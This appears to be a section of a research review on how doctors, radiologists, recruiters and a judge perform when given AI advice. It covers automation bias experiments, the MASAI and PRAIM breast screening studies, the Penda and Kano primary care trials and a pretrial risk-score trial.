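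The most detailed count comes from skin medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with links to its sources, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also make it possible to separate the cases by whether the AI was right:

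| | Decisions | Doctors right alone | Doctors right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The AI alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors who used it were less accurate than it was. They did save 31 right answers against wrong advice. But they refused correct advice 61 times, about twice as often. (In the remaining six cases, a doctor dropped a right answer that the AI had shared.)

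Getting a second look at each question probably doesn't explain why the doctors improved. All 110 corrections came in cases where the AI was right, and in the 44 cases where the doctor and the AI were both wrong, no doctor changed to the right answer.

The table also gives a rough idea of what would happen if this AI got worse. Its advice raised the doctors' accuracy by 16 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 18 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the advice would help on average until the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. At 60%, the AI would be less accurate than the doctors, but they would still do better with it than without it. A hospital that only checked whether the AI improved its doctors' accuracy could therefore miss a large decline in the AI's own accuracy.

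Few such comparisons exist for the newest models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other systems with eight doctors on simulated consultations in Polish. None of the doctors used any of the systems. This design can show whether a model outperforms doctors, but not whether a doctor would improve the model's answers or make them worse.

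### When the advice is wrong

AI errors that occur naturally are too few to study well. Chanda and colleagues had only 48 cases in which a doctor was right and the AI was wrong. Researchers can get more by planting errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a trial protocol, proposes planting errors that a trained doctor should be able to spot.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of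 the doctors in each group chose to consult the AI.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors given flawed advice named the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. The flawed advice contained errors on only half of the vignettes, so the gap on those vignettes would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest.

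Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the loss is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who gets a mistaken laboratory report will also reason badly, without any bias towards machines. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because every participant got advice from an AI.

Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by giving another group of doctors the same flawed text but attributing it to a senior colleague. If these doctors resisted it more often than those who thought it came from ChatGPT, the source would matter and "automation bias" would be the right name. If both groups did equally badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. The result would affect the remedy, because teaching doctors to distrust machines makes sense only if they trust machines more than they trust other sources.

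The trial also needed a group with no advice, because the 14-point gap between good and bad advice combines any harm from the bad advice with the missed benefit of the good advice. In Goh's trial, American doctors without AI scored 74% on a similar rubric, about the same as the doctors given flawed advice here. The doctors and conditions differed, so this doesn't show how the Pakistani doctors would have scored unaided. But if they too would have scored about 74%, the planted errors cancelled the benefit of the AI without making the doctors worse than they would have been without it.

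In other experiments, wrong AI advice did make experts less accurate than they were unaided. In Chanda's study, accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 52% to 34%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which accuracy also fell below the baseline when the AI was wrong.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that the ratings came from a new AI. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,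 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A hospital can't use these results to estimate how often its own radiologists would be misled, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong.

Wrong advice is harder to resist when it comes with convincing reasons. In Chanda's study, doctors who had been right kept their answer 92% of the time when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in its sources. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases. This is a correlation, and doctors who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it in the source. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues with nearly 800 people. Fluent explanations of wrong answers lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, but primary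 care doctors' accuracy stayed about the same. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

### Warning doctors about bad advice

If doctors can't always tell good advice from bad, a second opinion on the advice might help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a traffic-light signal for each case.

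According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings to set the light's color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or about as large as the harm in the earlier trial. The design doesn't show which cue caused the improvement, and an average over all six vignettes doesn't show whether the red lights also discouraged doctors from following some good advice.

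The larger doubt is whether the traffic light would catch errors that nobody had planted. GPT-5.1, one of the three models that rated the advice, had also produced the recommendations before the researchers altered them, so it could plausibly detect that the altered versions were wrong. But a model tends to rate its own mistakes as correct, and other models trained on much the same text may well do the same. The light would then be green or orange when a doctor most needed it to be red. Repeating the trial with natural errors would test this.

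Without warnings, doctors may not notice an AI's errors even when they see the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Doctors then treated a series of patients and saw who recovered. The treatment worked equally well for everybody, but most of the doctors kept giving it more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and judged that it helped them more. In a second experiment the treatment did nothing for anyone, and the result was the same. This is a concern for hospitals that rely on doctors to report AI errors, since the doctors in the study saw every outcome immediately.

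### Whose opinion comes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and colleagues, compared two ways of working with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnoses. Some of the 70 American doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, then read its analysis and revised. In both arrangements the system could present its own and the doctor's opinions side by side and criticise each.

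Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with the AI as second opinion and 85% with the AI first. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, which is close to the median). The differences between the two orders, and between doctors using the AI and the AI alone, were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that they were equal, because Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points between the orders and scored only 30 of the AI's answers.

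The vignettes came from Goh's trial, where GPT-4 had barely helped. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design. They may be right, but fewer of their doctors were also new to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it before, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than doctors who answered first on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that decide what happens to a patient. This seems to favor showing the AI's opinion at the start, but Xu and colleagues found that doctors who saw the AI's answer first became more likely to defer to it.

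Both results make sense if seeing the AI's advice first makes people follow it more. Everett's AI was better than the doctors, so following it usually helped. Suppose the AI-first order makes doctors accept 80% of correct advice instead of 65%, but resist only 40% of wrong advice instead of 65%. If only the AI is right in 20 cases and only the doctor is right in 5, the AI-first order adds three right answers and loses about one. If the AI then declines and those case numbers are reversed, the order that had looked best does the most damage, losing five right answers and adding less than one.

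Doctors are less likely to repeat an AI's mistake if they record their own judgement before seeing its answer. Most symptoms fit several diseases, so a doctor who has just read that the AI suspects a clot in the lung will look for signs of one and probably find some. If the AI is wrong, she is likely to be wrong in the same way. If she has already written down "pneumonia", she will know from the disagreement that at least one of them is wrong. Her written answer also lets the hospital count how often she and the AI disagree and, later, who was right. If doctors only record an answer after seeing the AI's, an agreement rate of 98% could mean that both are excellent or that the doctors have stopped thinking about the cases.

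The drawback of this protection is that people who have committed to an answer can be slow to give it up. Doctors who answered first in Everett's trial still improved after reading the AI's analysis. Their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Seeing the doctor's opinion first can also influence the AI. When Everett and colleagues had an AI analyse cases without the doctor's opinion, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of a sample of cases, compared with 48% when it could see the doctor's answers. They had told the system to ignore those answers while forming its own view, but it did not always do so. Sometimes the influence is useful. A table in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gives GPT-4o a score of 56.6% alone and 91.7% after it had seen an expert's input. But an AI that takes its answer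 from the expert can't check the expert, and as the study's title suggests, bad input can steer it toward harmful recommendations. The doctor and the AI should each answer before seeing the other's view, as the two human readers already do in some breast screening services.

### Recruiters, consultants and programmers

Fewer experiments have tested working professionals outside medicine. Margondai and colleagues review three. In one, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI help judging résumés. Those with the better AI read the résumés less carefully and did worse than those whose AI he had deliberately made imperfect. Presumably the recruiters had noticed that the good AI was usually right and stopped using their own judgment. This is a stronger result than the doctors' failure to match their AI's performance, because here the better AI led to worse decisions.

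In another experiment, management consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on tasks the AI could handle. On a task just beyond its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without AI. The two kinds of task can look alike to the person doing them. If a change in the work or the AI puts a task beyond the AI's ability, continuing to rely on it becomes harmful.

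The third experiment measured productivity instead of judgement, but it is relevant to whether users can tell how well they are doing. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved, so the slowdown may be out of date. The programmers' mistaken belief is a reason not to measure an AI's value by asking its users.

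### What vignettes cannot show

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who worked through prepared cases and knew they were in a study. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial with live simulated consultations, notes that most earlier randomised studies used written vignettes or similarly structured tasks. Vignettes supply the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to find by questioning and examining the patient. The doctor can make mistakes at that stage, before there is anything to show the AI.

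Prepared sets of cases also misrepresent how common a disease is. Suppose an AI's advice raises a reader's sensitivity by 10 percentage points and lowers her specificity by 2. In a test set of 50 women with cancer and 50 healthy women, she finds five more cancers and raises one more false alarm, an excellent trade-off. In 1,000 women at screening, of whom 8 have cancer, she finds fewer than one extra cancer on average and raises about 20 extra false alarms.

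The AI's errors are also too common. Qazi and colleagues put them in half of the cases seen by the group that received flawed advice. A doctor who meets an error once in 200 cases might check the AI's answers far less carefully, or might find the error odd because she is so used to good advice. An experiment with six vignettes is too small to show which would happen, and an hour-long experiment is too short to show whether her own skill would fade over years of using the AI.

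Workload may also affect how doctors use AI advice. Doctors in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each case and had no patients waiting. Checking an AI's sources takes time, and a busy doctor may skip it. Time pressure could also reduce the AI's influence, if doctors are too rushed to open its analysis at all.

Finally, a wrong answer on a vignette has no consequences for anyone. A doctor who could harm a patient or be sued may defend her own view more firmly, or may find it safer to follow the AI. There is weak evidence that doctors behave differently in clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether doctors were copying the AI's assessments into their notes. A classifier trained to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the AI's help from those of doctors who didn't was hardly better than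 guessing. These doctors may have been thinking for themselves, or they may have paid the AI little attention.

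## Field trials in screening, primary care and courts

Field trials avoid several weaknesses of vignettes because the experts make decisions about real patients or defendants under their normal workload. Few such trials exist. The largest took place in Swedish breast screening, and smaller ones in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics and an American court.

### The MASAI screening trial

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to ordinary mammography screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

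In the AI group, two radiologists read each scan with the top risk score of 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The AI added marks to scans scoring 8 or more, and the radiologists could also see the score. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers set the threshold at 10 because cancer becomes much more common at that score.

This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Ordinary screening needs about 200 readings for every 100 women. A 44% cut leaves about 112, so roughly 12 women in 100 still had two readers. The 44% figure comes from a 2023 interim report. The reduction in reading time may be smaller, because a scan with marks on it may take longer to read than one without.

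| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI arrangement missed more cancers than two readers do. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they would accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper limit is below 1.20, the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

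The result was only just within the margin. By a simple calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* still presents the 12% difference as an established reduction. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

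The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. If the AI group had found those 76 extra cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers.

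Since the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screen would have found some of them, and finding them sooner may help those women. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would only do harm. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which makes benefit more plausible. The next round of screening would provide better evidence, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if the AI mostly found cancers early.

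MASAI also changed several things at once. The AI group had fewer readers, and those readers saw scores and marks. A radiologist may look less closely at a scan she knows scored 2 and more closely at one that scored 10. The trial measured the combined effect, so a hospital that adopts only the triage or only the marks can't assume it will get the same results.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists further limits: the trial tested one AI system, in one country, on one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Experience matters because a single reader now handles most scans, and wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists much more easily in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

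The software was also old by the time the results appeared. The trial used Transpara version 1.7 on women screened in 2021 and 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in 2026. A hospital that buys the software today will probably get a newer version, which may give its top score to different scans. Larsen and colleagues found that an update can move individual cancers out of the top score even when it raises the share of cancers that receive it.

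In February 2025 the UK government announced EDITH, a much larger trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, to test whether one specialist with AI can do the reading that now takes two. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that randomised trials are under way in the UK, Norway and Australia. British women are screened every three years, so EDITH will need a longer follow-up than MASAI to count interval cancers.

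### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. During the visit, each time the clinician finishes a field in her notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a system called AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o to be checked. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which she can open or ignore, and a serious one produces a red pop-up, which she must acknowledge before going on. She can then change her decision or keep it.

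This design follows the order that best protects independent judgement, because the clinician commits to a diagnosis before she sees any comment on it.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of AI Consult at Penda's clinics, covering 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history than those without it.

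The physician raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of raters was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real difference, so it does not explain the improvement.

The raters saw only the notes, which is a more serious problem. They could not tell a clinician who asked about allergies but did not write down the answer from one who never asked. By the end of the study, notes written with AI Consult were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without it. Some of the fall in errors, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better records of the same care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the paper's authors.

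Penda also worked to get clinicians to act on the alerts. Clinicians often ignored them in the first month, so Penda coached them and told each one how often she left red alerts unresolved compared with her colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Among clinicians without the tool, it stayed at about 40%, which Penda could measure because the system ran silently for them. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards.

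The coaching may have improved care, but it may also have taught clinicians to write notes that meet the AI's criteria. Korom and colleagues raise the second possibility to explain why ratings by GPT-4.1 and o3, two other OpenAI models, showed larger improvements than physicians' ratings of the same notes.

The patients' reports were weaker evidence of a benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

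### The randomised trial at Penda

The next study measured patient outcomes as its main result. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had been assigned AI Consult. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

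The trial's main result was less favourable than the earlier study's, and random assignment alone can't explain the difference because both studies assigned clinicians at random. The trial measured a different outcome, and Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the advice. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

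Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group, so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups saw patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where the AI group had most of its patients, the AI looks worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

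| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Differences between clinicians can have the same effect if a few clinicians with high failure rates see many of one group's patients.

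The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it depends heavily on the statistical model because there were only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. The estimated effect favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent confirmations.

The trial was also too small to detect a moderate benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for a tool that comments on notes. Preventing a quarter of failures would easily justify the model's cost of four US cents per patient, but a trial of this size would probably miss it. Deaths and hospital admissions affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other, and detecting a modest difference in these outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients. With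 so few events, the trial can't rule out rare harms either.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in 28.4%.

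These figures suggest that clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, as the doctors in several controlled experiments did. But the panel's two judgements are not independent, because a physician who thinks the advice is right will naturally think it was wrong to ignore it. Clinicians may also have had good but unrecorded reasons to ignore the advice, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test.

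Reviewing alerts also can't show how often the AI failed to warn the clinician when it should have. In the earlier study, Penda reviewed seven reports of actual or possible harm to patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three cases, AI Consult had given a warning that might have helped. In three others, it had failed to suggest a safer course, including when an unsafe drug was prescribed in early pregnancy.

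Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, first released in May 2024. Newer models would probably notice more problems, so the results likely understate how many errors AI could catch today. But the panel already approved of more than nine in ten red alerts, so better advice in those alerts could help only a little, and only if clinicians acted on it.

### A second opinion in Kano

A study in Kano, Nigeria, avoided relying on notes by having a physician examine every patient. The working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 visits to two private clinics between January and May 2025.

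A community health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice could not harm anyone. The physician also rated the health worker's original and revised plans, without being told which was which. The researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

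Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. In 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a necessary medicine, but they included more useless tests.

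The laboratory results were no better. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the original plans included an anaemia test for four and the revised plans for five, although the AI's comments led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests overall. The revised plans also contained 30 fewer malaria tests, which mostly avoided unnecessary tests, since malaria was rare at that time of year. In one case, the AI advised confirming malaria with a test before treating the patient. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

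The physicians were an imperfect standard too. They would have tested only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, the same number the health workers had originally planned to test. The laboratory tests are therefore a useful second standard, though they cover only three conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues also found that health workers barely distinguished the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. The AI made nearly four suggestions per patient, and the researchers used GPT-5 to sort them by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would, and 35% would take it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that took it further away.

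Part of the problem may have been incomplete information, because a health worker who misses a symptom can't report it to the AI. The researchers tested this by giving the AI the physician's description of the patient along with the health worker's plan. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

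The paper does not name the model that gave the advice, but the dates show it is no newer than early 2025. A current model might make better suggestions from the same notes, but it would still depend on what the health worker had asked and observed.

### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

All three primary care studies show more improvement on paper than in people:

| | Judged from the written record | Judged from the patient |
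|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% against 4.3% not feeling better, possibly chance |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of a better rating for the treatment plan 1.71 times as high | Odds of treatment failure 0.77 times as high, possibly chance |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Share of plans with an error down 15.8 points | Share of plans with an error down 0.9 points, possibly chance |

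The Nigerian comparison is the most informative because both kinds of reviewer judged some of the same plans. Academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the plans for 59 of them, chosen mainly because the on-site physicians had seen serious problems or large changes. The academic physicians reported the 15.8-point fall. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a fall of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

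Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure. The AI's comments led health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians gave the workers more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets. Neither the notes nor a blood test can establish which group's judgment was better.

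Most patients in primary care also get better whatever the clinician does. Among visits without AI Consult in the 2025 Penda study, the published results imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57%, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better after eight days. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If one in 50 of these errors leads to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent one to two failures per 1,000 patients. That would be a real benefit, but the 2026 trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about ten or more per 1,000.

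Some benefits also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, so a 14-day follow-up can't show whether the treatment helped. A trial can therefore underestimate the benefit of a better plan, while a review of notes can overestimate it.

A good plan can also fail at follow-up. In the 2026 trial, clinicians identified about half of the eligible patients as at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5 to 6% of those they identified, with or without AI.

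Asking patients is an unreliable substitute, because patients may want the wrong treatment. In the 2025 Penda study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An AI that persuaded clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore increase the share of patients who go elsewhere, even though prescribing had improved.

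The clinicians' opinions are an even weaker guide. Health workers in Kano reported an AI error after 0.5% of visits, but in a survey at the end, 56% agreed that the AI had made errors. They had to fill in an explanation to report an error, which may be why they reported so few.

### A risk score for a judge

Evidence from courts is much scarcer. One randomised trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a signed promise or demand cash bail. In a randomly chosen share of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that uses age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime.

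Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed preliminary data in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were weak signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

It is hard to judge whether the decisions were correct because nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) shows how random assignment helps with this problem.

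Suppose the judge sees 1,000 defendants with a score and 1,000 without. In each group, she releases 700 on a promise and demands bail from the other 300. Of those released, 140 without a score and 120 with one later miss court or commit a crime. Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each group would have done so if released on a promise. With the score, the judge must therefore have demanded bail from about 20 more of these people and about 20 fewer who would have caused no trouble. The researchers can work this out without knowing who those people are.

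In the real trial, the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. The same analysis found that following the score automatically, without a judge, would have produced worse decisions. The medical trials in this section did not include a comparison with the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity.

The score dates from the early 2010s and is simple enough to calculate by hand, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would use a modern system that could read the whole case file. The result may also reflect that a judge who already knows the defendant's age and criminal record learns little from a score computed from them.

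## AI readers observed in routine breast screening

Some screening services have introduced AI without assigning women to it at random. Studies of these services can include more sites, machines and readers than most trials, but researchers have to work out whether a difference in results comes from the AI or from how people chose to use it.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM, one of the largest of these studies, covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In German screening, two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

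Each radiologist could read a scan in the usual software or in a viewer with an AI made by Vara, a Berlin company whose employees co-wrote the study. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. For 59% of these women, only one radiologist used it.

The viewer has two functions. The first tags a scan as "normal" when the AI is confident that it shows no cancer. It tagged 57% of all scans. The radiologist sees the tag in her case list before she opens the scan, but she still has to read the scan.

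The second function, the safety net, covers the roughly 1.5% of scans the AI rates most suspicious. The viewer shows no AI result while the radiologist first reads one of these scans. If she clears it, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider, and she can accept or reject the alert. Because the alert appears only after her verdict, it can't bias her first reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the normal tag, which can bias that reading, may reduce recalls partly through automation bias.

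In the AI group, the safety net worked as follows:

| | Women |
|---|---|
| AI score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist cleared the scan and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted about half the alerts, and one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. The 204 cancers are 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed them. That claim may be too strong, because the second radiologist could have flagged some of the same scans.

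Radiologists also caught some of the AI's mistakes. They sent 8,032 scans the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. In a simulation where nobody read the scans tagged as normal, those 20 cancers were missed, but the AI group still found 16.7% more cancers than the control group and recalled 15% fewer women.

The simulation assumes that only the 20 cancers would be missed if radiologists didn't read these scans. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI rated normal, 1.8 times the rate in the AI group. The normal tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less careful, and careful reading would then have found more than 20. But the numbers are small, and radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of women with scans rated normal than the control group did, which is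 evidence against that explanation.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM's main results, which are adjusted estimates, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

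The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left the control group with more suspicious scans and more cancers, which made the AI look less useful than it was. The radiologists switched because, for much of the study, the AI viewer could not zoom in on all four images at once, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same software.

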